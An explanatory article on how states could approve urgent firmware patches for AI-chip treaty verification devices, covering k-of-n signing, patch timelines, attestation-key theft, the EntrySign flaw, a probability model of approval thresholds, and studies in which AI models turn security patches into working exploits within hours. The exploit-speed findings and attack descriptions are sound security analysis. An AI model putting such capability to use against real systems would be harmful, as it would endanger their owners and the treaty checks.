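# Emergency security patches for treaty verification firmware that several states must approve

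## What is verification firmware, and who has to agree before it changes?

Verification firmware is the low-level software of a device that monitors compliance with an agreement. In proposals for agreements on artificial intelligence, the device sits beside the specialised chips that train and run AI models, measures what those chips do, and reports whether their work stays within agreed limits. Governments that distrust each other would all depend on these reports, so none could let another change the firmware alone. Designers therefore propose that a device install new firmware only after several states have signed it. This rule makes it harder to fix a security flaw quickly, because every signing state wants time to check the new firmware before signing it.

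No treaty uses such devices as of December 2026, so evidence on how states would handle an urgent patch has to come from published designs and fields with a similar problem, such as arms control, product certification and blockchain governance.

### A monitor beside the chip

*Technical Options for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (Petrie and Aarne, 2025) describes in detail one such device, called a flexHEG. It has two main parts. The guarantee processor is a small computer that collects measurements from the AI chip and checks them against rules. The secure enclosure is a physical barrier around the hardware that either shows traces of tampering afterwards or disables the chip when someone tampers with it.

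The processor could use several kinds of measurement. The chip's memory holds the model, so reading that memory would reveal the model's architecture. Instructions sent to the chip show what kind of work it is doing, provided the chip executes them. Network traffic shows how chips work together, and built-in counters tally arithmetic operations. Power consumption is hard to fake without altering the hardware. If the processor combines several of these measurements, a cheat has to falsify all of them consistently.

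Firmware uses the measurements to determine whether a training run met the agreed rule. Suppose an agreement caps the number of operations that may go into training one model. A large training run spreads over thousands of chips, and a developer could pass it off as many small, unrelated runs. Petrie and Aarne sketch a countermeasure in which each device logs the operations behind the data on its chip and attaches the log to any data it sends to another chip. The receiving device merges the two logs source by source so that it does not count the same work twice. For a million sources, the log takes up roughly 30 megabytes. At the end, the device issues a signed certificate that the run met the rule, which the owner can show to other states without revealing anything else about the model. The firmware does all of this bookkeeping, and a small change to the merging step could make a forbidden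 run look like a permitted one.

A rival state might believe the certificate partly because the guarantee processor can be much simpler than an AI chip. Its makers can publish the design, and inspectors can compare it with physical scans of randomly chosen devices. Suspicion would remain, however. Aarne and Petrie (2025), in *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees*, recall the speculation that the US National Security Agency planted subtle weaknesses in two encryption standards, DES and Dual_EC_DRBG. They propose a joint design process in which the participants must justify every choice to each other. If states cannot cooperate that closely, each bloc could build its own processor to a common specification, and the device would lock down whenever the two outputs disagreed. (An urgent fix would then probably have to reach both processors at once, since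 a patched and an unpatched one might disagree.) Aarne and Petrie also want inspectors to test a random sample of finished devices. Sampling one in every thousand would give inspectors a 63 percent chance of picking at least one from a batch of 1,000 doctored devices.

These measures establish trust in the device when it leaves the factory. A firmware update can undo them, because the new code runs inside the trusted enclosure and can use the trusted keys.

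### The tools behind an update

Five ideas from computer security recur in every proposal for updating such a device.

A hash is a short fingerprint of a file. The common SHA-256 method turns a file of any length into a 256-bit hash, and changing a single character of the file produces a completely different hash. Nobody knows a practical way to make two different files with the same SHA-256 hash, so the hash can be used to identify the file.

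To create a digital signature, the signer uses a secret private key, usually on a hash of the document. Anyone with the matching public key can check the result. A valid signature shows that somebody with the private key signed exactly those bytes, but not that they read or understood them. Many devices perform this check each time they start, a process called secure boot, and run only firmware with a valid signature. Petrie and Aarne describe a physical attack in which disturbing the chip's voltage during the check makes an unprotected device accept firmware it should reject.

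Rollback protection stops a device from returning to an older firmware version. The device keeps a version number in secure memory and rejects any firmware with a lower number. Without this check, an attacker could reinstall an older version, whose signatures are still valid, and exploit a flaw that a later version had fixed.

Attestation lets an inspector check remotely which firmware a device is running. The device's hardware hashes the firmware as it loads and signs the hash with a key that should never leave the chip. The inspector compares that hash with the hash of the approved version. A match identifies the firmware but does not show whether it has flaws.

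The last of the five, the reproducible build, links the code people read to the code devices run. Programmers write source code, and a compiler translates it into a binary, the file of machine instructions that goes onto the device. A build is reproducible if everyone who compiles the same source with the same tools gets an identical binary. Each state can then compile the code it has reviewed, hash the binary and compare the result with the hash it has been asked to sign. If builds are not reproducible, a state may review harmless source code and then sign a binary that contains other code.

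### Counting the signatures

A phone accepts an update that carries its manufacturer's signature. A treaty device can check signatures in the same way, but rival states have no single authority that they all trust to sign updates. Petrie and Aarne therefore suggest k-of-n approval, which means a device accepts an update once k of its n approvers have signed it. Each approver is a state or a group of states.

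The paper gives the rule as a short pseudocode function, `verify_firmware_update`. It takes four inputs: the firmware binary, a list of signatures, each with a signer's name, a table of authorised signers and their public keys, and the number k. The number n is not a separate input because it is the length of the table.

1. It computes the SHA-256 hash of the binary.
2. It creates an empty set, `valid_signers`, for the approvers it has counted.
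3. It takes the first signature on the list. If the name attached to it is missing from the table, the function skips to the next signature.
4. If the name is already in the set, the function skips that signature too, so nobody counts twice.
5. Otherwise it looks up the signer's public key in the table and checks the signature against the hash.
6. If the signature is valid, it adds the name to the set. An invalid signature has no effect, and the same approver can still supply a good one later in the list.
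7. As soon as the set holds k names, the function returns "true" and the device may install the firmware.
8. If the list runs out first, the function returns "false".

An update might need signatures from k = 4 of five approvers, A to E. The device receives signatures from A, B, B again, an outsider F, C and D, in that order. B's second signature and F's don't count, so the total reaches four with D's signature and the device accepts the update. E never signed, but the signatures don't show whether E refused, was still reviewing the update or never received it. Petrie and Aarne think that proving a state did not sign would probably take hardware-backed evidence from every device that holds that state's private key.

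The signatures in this sketch cover only the hash of the firmware binary. If an update's version number, expiry date and device type are in a separate, unsigned file, an attacker can change them without invalidating any signature. The attacker could relabel version 7, which has a known flaw, as version 9 to get it past the rollback protection. Deleting the expiry date would make a temporary fix permanent, and changing the device type could put firmware for one circuit board onto another, where nobody has tested it. To prevent this, the firmware's author can write all three facts into the firmware image, so that the hash covers them, or the approvers can sign a small document, usually called metadata, that contains them and the hash. The pseudocode is only an outline, and Petrie and Aarne do list rollback protection among the features the processor needs. Anyone building a real system would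 have to decide where to store the version number before the first signature is made.

The device must also store the signer table and the value of k where an attacker cannot edit them, because the function takes both as inputs. Petrie and Aarne intend that an update may change the rules for later updates, including who the approvers are and how many must sign each kind of change, since thresholds may differ. A patch presented as a fix for a memory error could therefore also add an entry to the signer table. Because the function distinguishes signers by name, a state with two names in the table would have two votes.

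### One patch from discovery to attestation

In this hypothetical example, the code that merges logs from other chips has a flaw that lets an attacker use a malformed log to run their own software on the device. The flawed firmware is version 7, and four of the five approvers must sign any update. The days in this timeline are invented to show which steps take time.

| Day | Stage | What happens | What opens or closes |
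|---|---|---|---|
| Before 0 | – | Version 7 is in use, and somebody becomes able to exploit the flaw | The exposure window opens |
| 0 | Discovery | An engineer finds the flaw and reports it | – |
| 6 | Fix | The patch author finishes version 8 | – |
| 7 | Review | All five approvers receive the source code and the binary | The review window and the patch gap open |
| 21 | Signing | The fourth signature arrives | The review window closes |
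| 22 | Delivery | Data centre operators receive the signed update | – |
| 22–111 | Installation | Operators install version 8 device by device | The patch gap and the exposure window close with the last device |
| 112 | Attestation | The last device has reported version 8 | Other states can confirm that the windows have closed |

The exposure window runs from when someone could first exploit the flaw until every affected device is fixed or shut off. It may start long before day 0, possibly on a date nobody ever learns. The patch gap is the part of that window from when the fix becomes visible until it is installed. Fixes to ordinary commercial software usually become visible on release, but under k-of-n approval the fix becomes visible on day 7, when five governments can compare version 8 with version 7 and work out what was wrong. The approvers' review is urgent because starting it opens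 the patch gap.

Petrie and Aarne discuss two ways to get updates onto the devices. Operators can install updates when they choose, which is enough if the device only issues attestations, because other states can discount an attestation that reveals an old version. If the device has to enforce new rules, they suggest licences. A chip must receive a fresh licence from time to time to keep working, and each licence specifies the lowest firmware version it allows. A licence can arrive by any channel, so no internet connection is necessary. The weakness is that if licences last three months, an operator can ignore an update for that long. In the example, a device that renewed its licence on day 21 can run version 7 for another 90 days, until day 111.

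So the patch gap lasts up to 104 days, of which review and signing take 14. Halving the review window without changing the licences would shorten the gap by a week. Shorter licences would cut more time, but they would also mean more work for operators and a higher risk of accidental stoppages. Petrie and Aarne suggest easing the burden with data diodes, one-way links that bring licences into a facility and let no data out by the same path.

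Installation removes the flaw, and attestation, the final stage, only lets the other states know the flaw is gone. If an attacker used the flaw to steal a device's signing key before day 111, those states would have reason to doubt the device's attestation.

### Who handles the patch, and what they want

The patch author might be a manufacturer, a joint engineering team or the staff of an international body. The author wants to fix the flaw and avoid blame for it. An author who answers to one government may also have orders to secretly add something to the patch, and an emergency is a good time to do it because everyone is in a hurry.

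An approver wants to be safe from both the flaw and the other states. Signing makes it partly responsible for code that somebody else wrote. Declining to sign on any one day does it little harm, at least while the flaw seems theoretical.

The host state is the state where the monitored chips and the monitoring devices are located. It wants to keep its data centres running and its secrets inside them. Patching is partly in its own interest, because a flaw in a device that can read a chip's memory might let a foreign intelligence service read it too. But the host's operators physically control the devices and decide when to install patches.

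A state may also already have an exploit, meaning a working method of attacking the flaw. It benefits from every day the patch is delayed, by an amount that depends on its goal. Aarne and Petrie point out that breaking rules on the development of AI models would require compromising a large number of chips, whereas getting a powerful model out of the monitored system may take only one device. A state that wants to steal a model could therefore still do so after 99 percent of devices have been patched.

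One government can fill all of these roles. The United States and China would each host a large share of the chips and certainly insist on being approvers, and both have intelligence services that routinely look for exploits. The k-of-n rule does not distinguish between a state that withholds its signature because it found something suspicious and one that withholds it to keep an attack working.

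Approving a patch quickly gives the states little time to look for hidden changes, and one hidden change could corrupt every report the devices make from then on. But until the patch is approved, the devices stay open to an attack that a growing number of officials in several countries know how to carry out. Lowering k, the number of approvals required, speeds up the fix but lets a dishonest author succeed by fooling fewer states. Raising k has the opposite effects and also makes it easier for one state to stall. Shutting the devices off in the meantime stops the attack, but then either the monitoring stops too or the host state loses the use of its chips.

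### Where things stand in late 2026

Governments are not yet close to an agreement that would need verification firmware. During Donald Trump's visit to China in May 2026, he and Xi Jinping agreed that their governments should hold talks on AI, according to Xinhua's *China, U.S. agree on intergovernmental dialogue on AI* (2026). Xi's visit to Washington in September produced a standing dialogue on "super intelligence", the Trump administration's preferred word for AI, and a communication channel for incidents. China's State Council confirmed both, according to ChinaTechNews.com's *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026). *US and China agree a super intelligence dialogue and incident channel* (Stan, 2026) notes that the White House did not define an incident. It also quotes the White House science adviser, Michael Kratsios, who insisted that the dialogue must not drift toward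 global governance. The summit ended without a formal AI agreement, according to *Before the first AI crisis* (Kelly, Mishra and Murphy, 2026).

In November, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said that the two sides expected to exchange practices for testing advanced models before release, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026) reported that after the two presidents met in Shenzhen, Bessent announced that they had agreed to keep humans involved in military decisions that use AI. It also reported that they would next meet in mid-December, at the G20 summit in Miami. Neither government had explained how the military understanding would work by 28 November, when Udinmwen (2026) wrote about it in *Trump and Xi agreed to keep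 humans in charge of military AI*. The terms announced so far don't mention monitoring devices. An incident channel could one day carry a warning about a flaw in shared equipment, but the two countries would need to have such equipment first.

Outside government, interest in verification has grown. On 28 July, leading figures from the major AI developers asked the US government to support tools for pacing AI development, according to Amodo's *AI Verification is needed for the US & China*. Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025) had already drafted an agreement, led by the United States and China, that would limit the scale of AI training and rely heavily on verification. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) compared eight such proposals and found that four include verification mechanisms on the chip itself, three include licensing through firmware, and seven include on-site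 inspectors. *US-China Verification of Frontier AI* (Shih, Song and colleagues, 24 November 2026) describes some of the available mechanisms as more mature than others and calls for more research and testing.

The hardware is also years away. In *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*, Ansari (2026) rated 20 mechanisms for feasibility and concluded that the ones a treaty would need most are the least mature. On-chip metering, the category that includes flexHEG, is rated "requires R&D", which covers ideas that are technically plausible but lack working prototypes. That rating is slightly harsh, since Petrie and Aarne mention a flexHEG prototype that measures power consumption, but measuring power is far from enforcing a treaty. Ansari cites an estimate of 18 months to four years for development and another four years for wide deployment, which from today means roughly 2032 to 2034.

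Changing the firmware on existing chips would be faster, so a government in a hurry would probably start there. But chips with secure boot run only firmware that their manufacturer has signed. The first verification firmware to reach a data centre might therefore have only one approver, the company that made the chips.

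## Which flaws are urgent, and how quickly does a fix become an attack?

Chip makers usually rank flaws in their firmware with the Common Vulnerability Scoring System, which runs from 0 to 10. A flaw scores higher if a stranger can exploit it over the internet and lower if the attacker first needs administrator rights on the machine. That ranking makes little sense for a treaty device, because the host state's operators have administrator rights from the first day. Who gains from a flaw and how much damage remains after the patch matter more for a treaty.

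### Five kinds of flaw

| What the flaw allows | Who gains most | What remains after every device has the patch |
|---|---|---|
| Forging readings | The host state, which can hide a forbidden training run | Doubt about every report from the exposure window |
| Leaking the host's secrets | Foreign intelligence services | The stolen models and data |
| Switching off a restriction | The host state | Any model trained while the restriction was off |
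| Stealing the attestation key | Anyone who wants to hide what a device is running | The stolen key, until somebody replaces it |
| Breaking the update check | Anyone who can get firmware to the device | Perhaps the attacker's own firmware, posing as the patched version |

Copying a model may take only hours, so a flaw that leaks one is urgent as soon as someone can exploit it. For the most part, forged readings and disabled restrictions help a host only while they last. A large training run takes weeks or months, so a patch in the first week would stop most of the cheating, unless the host needed only to forge the final certificate.

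Theft of an attestation key is harder to repair, as a case from the chip maker AMD shows. Its EPYC server processors can encrypt a customer's data so that even the server's owner cannot read it, and attestation tells the customer which firmware is protecting the data. To prevent old firmware from being reported as new, AMD gives each version its own signing key. The chip derives each key by repeatedly hashing a secret seed, using fewer hashes for newer firmware. Anyone with a newer key can work out the older ones by hashing further, but nobody can reverse the hash, so a thief with an old key cannot forge reports from newer firmware.

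Shen and Qin (2026), in *Insecure Despite Proven Updated*, got around this protection on one generation of the chips. Using only software, they extracted the seed itself and could then forge a valid report for any firmware version. Their attack starts from an old flaw in how the chip loads its firmware. AMD's *MilanLaunchy Firmware Loader* describes that flaw as mitigated in 2021, and the company told Shen and Qin that the key theft needed no action because it depended on the older flaw. But whoever controls the machine, which under a treaty would be the host state, can put the old firmware back, because the chip's permanent boot code has no rollback protection. Other states would have to discount every attestation from the affected chips until the chips were given new keys or replaced.

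An attacker may not need the key to forge an attestation report. In *Fabricked*, Schlüter, Wech and Shinde (2026) forged reports on AMD processors by using software that the server's operator controls to redirect data inside the server.

### EntrySign: a broken update check

A flaw in the update check is the most serious of the five kinds, because an attacker can use it to install firmware that forges readings, leaks secrets and ignores restrictions. The best-documented recent case is EntrySign, which AMD and Google made public in 2025. It affected microcode, the instructions inside a processor that control how it runs programs. AMD can change microcode after sale, but its processors should accept only changes AMD has signed.

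AMD signs a short fingerprint of the microcode patch, much as the approvers in the k-of-n scheme sign a hash. *AMD Microcode Signature Verification Vulnerability* (Solar Designer, 2025) quotes Google's explanation of the flaw. AMD had made the fingerprint with a function designed for another purpose. The Google researchers found a way to build a different patch with the same fingerprint, so AMD's genuine signature was also valid for their patch.

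Raising k from four to five would not have helped, because all five signatures on the original patch would also have been valid for the forgery. The attacker would copy signatures the states had honestly given to the original, so no state would be asked to sign the forgery and none could refuse. The outline by Petrie and Aarne uses SHA-256, for which no such attack is known, but a programming error in the step that counts signatures could have the same effect. Attestation might still expose the forgery if the hardware hashes the firmware with a sound function and the attacker does not have access to the attestation key.

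The repair was slow. Google reported the flaw on 25 September 2024, and AMD gave its customers a confidential fix in December. A PC maker accidentally released the fix in January. Google published an advisory on 3 February 2025, 131 days after its report, and withheld the full details until 5 March. AMD dates the fixes for most server chips to mid-December 2024, but it planned the fix for its newest server range for April 2025 and the fix for one range of embedded chips for May. It did not add its newest processor generation to the list of affected products until April.

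Ubuntu's *EntrySign* (2026) explains that an operating system update cannot fully solve the problem because the faulty check runs before the operating system starts. Owners also need new start-up firmware from the maker of their computer. Machines without it cannot verify AMD's new signature format, so they cannot load newer microcode. Updated versions of Linux give them the last compatible microcode, from October 2025. A treaty device that missed such a repair would also miss every later patch, unless the patch author kept issuing patches in the old format, which an attacker could forge.

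MiTAC's *AMD CPU Microcode Signature Verification Vulnerability* (2025) relays AMD's statement that it had no reports of real attacks. Some owners, however, want to keep the flaw. Kollenda's *The Angry Path to Zen* describes loading custom microcode onto unpatched machines for research. A host state could keep a few unpatched devices for the same purpose. AMD lets customers confirm through attestation that a machine has the fix, so the host would at least have to keep the unpatched devices out of the monitored system.

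### From patch to exploit in a day

EntrySign took months to fix, and attackers can now work much faster than that. They usually find the flaw by comparing the old version with the patched one, as the five governments in the earlier example could. This used to take skilled people a long time. The WannaCry attack of 2017 came 59 days after Microsoft released the relevant patch, and a public exploit for the 2023 Citrix Bleed flaw came about two weeks after its patch.

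In *Measuring LLMs' impact on N-day exploits*, Xiao, Abbott and colleagues (2026) at the AI company Anthropic measured how much AI speeds up turning a patch into an attack. They tested several of the company's models, including Claude Mythos Preview, its most capable at the time, on 18 security patches for the part of the Firefox browser that runs programs in web pages and 21 for the kernel, or core, of Windows.

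For Firefox, Xiao and colleagues gave a model the changed source code, the component's name, Mozilla's severity rating and two test builds, one from before the fix and one from after. They withheld the developers' test for the flaw, the security advisory and the original bug report. The model had a command line and a text editor but no internet access. It first had to write a program that crashed the old build but not the new one, which proved that it had found the right flaw. To count as a working exploit, the program then had to read a random secret from a file that web programs should never be able to reach, again only on the old build.

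Windows was harder because Microsoft does not publish the source code. The model received the compiled files from before and after each patch, a partial reconstruction of the old code, a list of changed functions and Microsoft's short advisory. It could try its attacks on a live Windows machine as an ordinary user. Crashing the whole machine counted as a first success. A full exploit had to raise the user's access to that of SYSTEM, the account with complete control. The graders recompiled each attack program and ran it on a fresh machine, and a second AI model checked for cheating.

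| Results for Mythos Preview | Firefox | Windows kernel |
|---|---|---|
| Patches tested | 18 | 21 |
| Flaws it could trigger (crashes) | 14 | 18 |
| Time to first crash | 12 minutes | 31 minutes |
| Time to all crashes | About 3 hours | Under 6 hours |
| Working exploits | 8 | 8 |
| Time to all exploits | About 12 hours | 18 hours |
| Cost | At most 3 million tokens per attempt | $2,200 for the crashes, $15,700 for the exploits |

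The 18-hour figure comes from SecurityWeek's *Claude Mythos Turns N-Days Into N-Hours With Rapid Exploit Creation*. The first Firefox exploit took just under an hour. Mozilla had published that fix in its source code 18 days before it released the patched browser, so an attacker with the same model could have had a working exploit more than two weeks before ordinary users could install the update. On Windows, each exploit cost about $2,000. Microsoft had rated 14 of the 21 flaws as less likely or unlikely to be exploited, and Mythos Preview triggered 13 of those. Approvers who postpone a patch because the flaw looks hard to exploit could underestimate the risk in the same way.

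Anthropic's public models performed worse, even with their safeguards off. Claude Opus 4.8 triggered 11 of the Firefox flaws and built two exploits. On Windows, it triggered 15 flaws but never gained full control.

The times somewhat understate how long a real attack would take. They are the fastest of three attempts at each flaw, and they exclude about two hours spent preparing the Windows files. Xiao and colleagues also tested Firefox's program engine by itself, so a real attacker would still have to break out of the rest of the browser. They did not include finding victims, delivering the exploit or avoiding detection. More than half of the patches in each group never led to a working exploit.

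The result holds up on a test that outsiders designed. *ExploitBench*, a benchmark by researchers at Carnegie Mellon University and the security company Bugcrowd, gives a model a vulnerable build of the engine inside the Chrome browser and the patch that fixes it. Cheng, Lucas and colleagues (2026) report in *Measuring LLMs' ability to develop exploits* that Mythos Preview gained full control of the engine for 21 of 41 flaws. They expected models of similar ability to become widely available within six to 12 months of May 2026.

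### Attacks outside the laboratory

Security companies track how quickly attackers exploit flaws with a measure called time to exploit. According to *The find-fix asymmetry* (xm4ch1ne, 2026), the incident-response company Mandiant counts the days from a patch's release to the first observed attack. The number is positive if defenders had some time to install the patch, and negative if attackers were using the flaw before a patch existed.

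Kutscher (2026), in *M-Trends 2026*, estimates that Mandiant's mean time from patch to exploitation was −7 days in 2025. It was 63 days in 2018 and −1 day in 2024, according to Help Net Security's *Attackers are handing off access in 22 seconds, Mandiant finds*. The mean alone cannot establish Kutscher's conclusion that attacks now routinely begin before the patch. If attackers exploit four flaws five days after the patch and a fifth flaw 55 days before it, the mean is −7 days, even though four of the five attacks came after the patch. The mean and median can differ widely in a similar measure, the time between a flaw's publication and its appearance on the US government's list of exploited flaws. Rapid7's *Threat Landscape Report 2026* (2026) gives a median of 5 days and a mean of 28.5 days.

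Attackers exploit some flaws before a fix exists, and approvers should treat those flaws differently. Hiding the patch from attackers then gains little, and each day of review prolongs the attack. If nobody has exploited the flaw, the review itself may reveal it to the first attacker. Approvers will often have to decide without knowing whether anyone has exploited the flaw.

Mandiant's mean covers only flaws that attackers exploited, in a year before Mythos Preview existed. More recent data again highlight the role of patches. Google's analysts counted 141 exploited flaws in the first eight months of 2026, against 127 in all of 2025 (Greig, 2026, *Google*). They attributed the rise to attackers quickly exploiting known, high-risk flaws, rather than to a surge in attacks on unknown ones. In November, *Google Finds AI Tool Turning Security Patches Into Exploits* (Laurente-Ticong, 2026) reported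 that Google had found an AI framework built to analyse patches and generate exploits from them.

One attack in August included the steps that Anthropic's test left out. *The Exploit Was the Bottleneck* (Ezra and Zhang, 2026), an article published by the investment firm a16z, describes how one person directed a few hundred AI agents against print-management software whose flaws had become public four days earlier. The agents wrote the exploits, found targets and broke into the first victim in under four hours. The security company GreyNoise eventually counted 395 compromised organisations. The model was cheap and its weights were free to download, so an attacker would not need access to a leading laboratory's best system.

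Defenders have not sped up to match. *Exploited Flaws Typically Take Three Months to Patch, Moody's Finds* (Poireault, October 2026) reports that organisations took a median of 87 days to patch flaws that attackers were known to exploit, and 107 days for other flaws. The credit-rating firm Moody's based these figures on February 2026 data about flaws disclosed over the previous two years. SecureWorld's *Corporate Perimeter Hygiene Lags Behind AI Threats, Report Shows* cites a lower figure of 59 days from an earlier Moody's report, for flaws used in ransomware attacks, and CISO Platform cites a median of 43 days from another annual survey. The samples differ, but even the lowest figure is far longer than the 12 to 18 hours in Anthropic's test, and these organisations did not need a foreign government to approve their patches.

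### Would a treaty device be any safer?

Almost all of this evidence comes from large programs on ordinary computers, many of them connected to the internet. A verification device could be isolated from the internet and run much less code. Isolation would stop an attack like the August campaign, whose agents found targets through an internet scanning service. But the device cannot be isolated from the host, because it has to read what the host's chips produce. In the earlier example, the attack arrives in a malformed log from a neighbouring chip, without any internet connection.

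Less code should mean fewer flaws. Xiao and colleagues recommend programming languages that prevent memory errors, which caused the crashes in their tests, and a small new device could use such a language from the start. But when a patch changes a dozen lines, an attacker has less code to search if the program is small. Some flaws in verification firmware would also be logic errors, such as a mistake in how the device merges two logs. Once a patch reveals such a mistake, the host may only have to send logs that trigger it.

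The larger difference is that the likely attacker is a state with the device in its own building. It can restart a device thousands of times, attach laboratory instruments and practise on a spare, all without having to search for a target or break into a network. Commercial chips offer limited protection against this. AMD's *SEV Firmware Arbitrary Code Execution* concerns an attack that requires physical access. AMD's design is not meant to address such attacks, although the company released extra protections anyway. A treaty device has to withstand them, which is why Petrie and Aarne put theirs inside a tamper-detecting enclosure. An exploit that involves opening the enclosure would probably take much longer than 12 hours and risk leaving traces. One that works through the device's normal inputs avoids both problems.

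Other states might not notice either way. Kutscher describes spies who break into routers and similar network equipment, which has little storage and cannot run ordinary security software. Some kept their access for nearly 400 days, while many organisations delete their logs after 90 days. A verification device would be just as hard to examine afterwards unless its designers gave it enough storage to keep records for a long time.

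Firmware updates also tend to reach devices slowly. The Hacker News reports that AMD's fixes for two flaws in its server processors are dated 12 August 2026, but the company planned to give server makers the complete platform firmware only in November and December, and fixes for embedded chips even later. Xiao and colleagues expect equipment with vendor-locked firmware and fixed maintenance windows to become more exposed as exploits get cheaper.

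If the flaw in the earlier example were like the eight Firefox flaws for which Mythos Preview built exploits, any of the five approvers could have a working attack a day after receiving version 8. That is almost two weeks before the fourth signature and more than three months before the last device has the fix. Nobody in these tests attacked a sealed device, so one day is a guess for flaws that the host can reach through normal inputs and too short for other flaws. But a host state that is also an approver would have the full source code, a device to practise on and probably the patch author's explanation of the flaw, which is more than Anthropic gave its model.

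## What does each extra signature cost, and what does it buy?

In a small model with five approvers, requiring four signatures instead of three cuts the chance that a doctored patch passes from 16 percent to 3 percent, but adds five days to the average wait for a fix. Requiring a fifth signature adds another ten days and lowers the risk by less than three percentage points. The model's inputs are illustrative guesses, because nobody has timed five governments reviewing a firmware patch.

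### A model of five approvers

The model makes five assumptions:

- Each approver works alone and answers after 10 days on average. The times follow an exponential distribution, so about one answer in five comes within two days and one in 20 takes more than a month.
- From the day the approvers receive the patch, the flaw has a 5 percent daily hazard of exploitation, meaning a roughly 5 percent chance each day that somebody exploits it for the first time.
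- If the patch contains a hidden change, each reviewer has a 0.3 probability of missing it and signing. A reviewer who finds it refuses.
- Everyone signs a clean patch.
- The patch author is not an approver.

Review times at the software site GitHub provide a rough check on the 10 days. GitHub's staff review advisories, the public notices that describe a flaw and its fix. *Characterizing and Modeling the GitHub Security Advisories Review Pipeline* (2026) measured the time from a patch's release to that review. The median was 2 days for advisories written on GitHub and 28 days for those imported from the US government's vulnerability database. The model's median of about 7 days lies between the two, but checking a notice is much less work than auditing firmware.

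**The wait.** An exponential distribution has no memory: a state that has already spent a week on the patch still needs 10 more days on average. While five states are reviewing, answers therefore arrive five times as fast as they would from one state, and the first takes 10/5 = 2 days on average. Four states are then still at work, so the next answer takes another 10/4 = 2.5 days. The remaining gaps are 3.3, 5 and 10 days. The expected wait for the k-th signature is the sum of the first k gaps:

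10 × (1/5 + 1/4 + … + 1/(6 − k)) days

When three signatures are required (k = 3), approval takes an average of 2 + 2.5 + 3.3 = 7.8 days. The last signature is slow because it depends on the slowest state. Approval takes more than 30 days for 23 percent of patches when five signatures are required, compared with 2 percent when four are required.

An attacker may exploit the flaw while the patch waits for each state's answer. With five states reviewing, answers arrive at a rate of 0.5 a day and attacks at 0.05 a day, so the next answer comes before the first attack with probability 0.5/(0.5 + 0.05) = 0.909. That probability falls to 0.4/0.45 = 0.889 with four states left and 0.3/0.35 = 0.857 with three. If three signatures are required (k = 3), the chance of exploitation before approval is 1 − (0.909 × 0.889 × 0.857) = 0.31, or 31 percent.

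A doctored patch passes if at least k of the five reviewers miss the hidden change. Suppose each reviewer independently has a 0.3 chance of missing it. For k = 4, either all five miss it (0.3⁵ = 0.0024) or exactly four do, which can happen in five ways (5 × 0.3⁴ × 0.7 = 0.0284). The total is 3.1 percent.

| Signatures required (k) | Average wait | Exploited before approval | Doctored patch passes | Refusals that block a patch |
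|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.0 days | 9% | 83% | 5 |
| 2 | 4.5 days | 19% | 47% | 4 |
| 3 | 7.8 days | 31% | 16% | 3 |
| 4 | 12.8 days | 45% | 3.1% | 2 |
| 5 | 22.8 days | 63% | 0.24% | 1 |

The two risks in the table are not directly comparable, because every patch leaves a flaw open during review but few patches will be doctored. Suppose one patch in 20 is. The fourth signature raises the chance of exploitation by 14 percentage points on every patch and prevents 13 points of risk on one patch in 20. It is worth having only if a successful hidden change does at least 21 times as much harm as an exploited flaw. That seems plausible for a change that corrupts every device's reports for years. For the fifth signature the ratio would have to be about 130, which is much harder to defend. (Both ratios ignore the cost of blocking a doctored patch, which leaves the original flaw unfixed.)

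Requiring all five signatures also makes the system fragile, because a single refusal blocks a patch. When k of n reviewers must sign, it takes n − k + 1 refusals to block one. If each reviewer wrongly rejected one clean patch in 20, requiring all five signatures would block 23 percent of clean patches. Requiring four would block 2.3 percent, and requiring three would block about 0.1 percent.

Excluding the author's government from the approvers makes a doctored patch much less likely to pass. If that government were one of the five approvers and always signed its own work, the patch would need to fool only k − 1 of the other four. Its chance of passing would rise to 35 percent for k = 3, 8.4 percent for k = 4 and 0.8 percent for k = 5. The same figures apply if the author's government is excluded but one approver secretly works with it.

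Reviewers could make approval somewhat safer without adding a signature by sharing what they find. In the model, a state that discovers a hidden change quietly refuses while the others carry on. If it could immediately show them proof, the patch would pass only when the first k states to answer had all missed the change, a chance of 0.3ᵏ. For k = 3 that is 2.7 percent, which is slightly safer and five days faster than requiring four signatures without sharing. The other states would need to be able to check the finding themselves, since a state that wanted to block the patch could invent one.

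The threshold need not be the same for every update either. Petrie and Aarne suggest a supermajority for changes to the whole system and a smaller majority for changing a parameter within a set range. The model supports this if small changes are easier to check. At a miss rate of 0.1, 0.9 percent of doctored patches would get through with three signatures, a smaller share than with four signatures at a miss rate of 0.3. If a patch's author can fix a flaw by tightening a parameter, they should probably do that first and rewrite the code later.

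### Reviewers who share blind spots

The model multiplies the reviewers' miss rates, which is correct only if the states make mistakes independently. Software engineers once relied on a similar assumption to make critical systems reliable. They had separate teams write the same program, ran all the versions together and took the majority's output. Knight and Leveson tested whether such versions fail independently in *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming*. Teaching notes from the University of Washington report that similar errors often arose in separately written versions, so extra versions may bring an additive benefit but not a multiplicative one.

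AI reviewers, which every approver would probably use in an emergency, have the same weakness. *Can Agentic Code Review Catch Vulnerabilities Before They Are Merged?* (Yang, Yang and colleagues, 2026) tested eight AI agents on 265 real code changes, almost all of which had introduced a security flaw. Three of the best agents each missed between 22 and 25 percent of the flaws. If their mistakes had been independent, about 1.3 percent of the flaws would have got past all three, but 10 percent did. All eight agents missed the same 23 flaws, when independent mistakes would have left fewer than one.

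Yang and colleagues cannot tell whether the overlap comes from hard tasks, shared training data or errors in their grading. For an approver, a flaw that every reviewer misses because it is hard to find is as bad as one they all miss because they share a blind spot. The three agents ran on models from two American companies and one Chinese company, so giving each state its own national AI reviewer might not help much.

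*Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (Kohli, 2026) estimates that a panel of n members is worth n/(1 + (n − 1)φ) independent votes, where φ is the average correlation between two members' errors. When nine AI models from seven families judged how pairs of sentences relate to each other, their errors had a correlation of 0.39, so the panel was worth 2.2 votes. At that correlation, five judges would be worth just under two votes, and no panel of any size could exceed 2.6. More accurate reviewers may not solve the problem, because *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that errors are more strongly correlated among more accurate models, as well as among models from the same developer.

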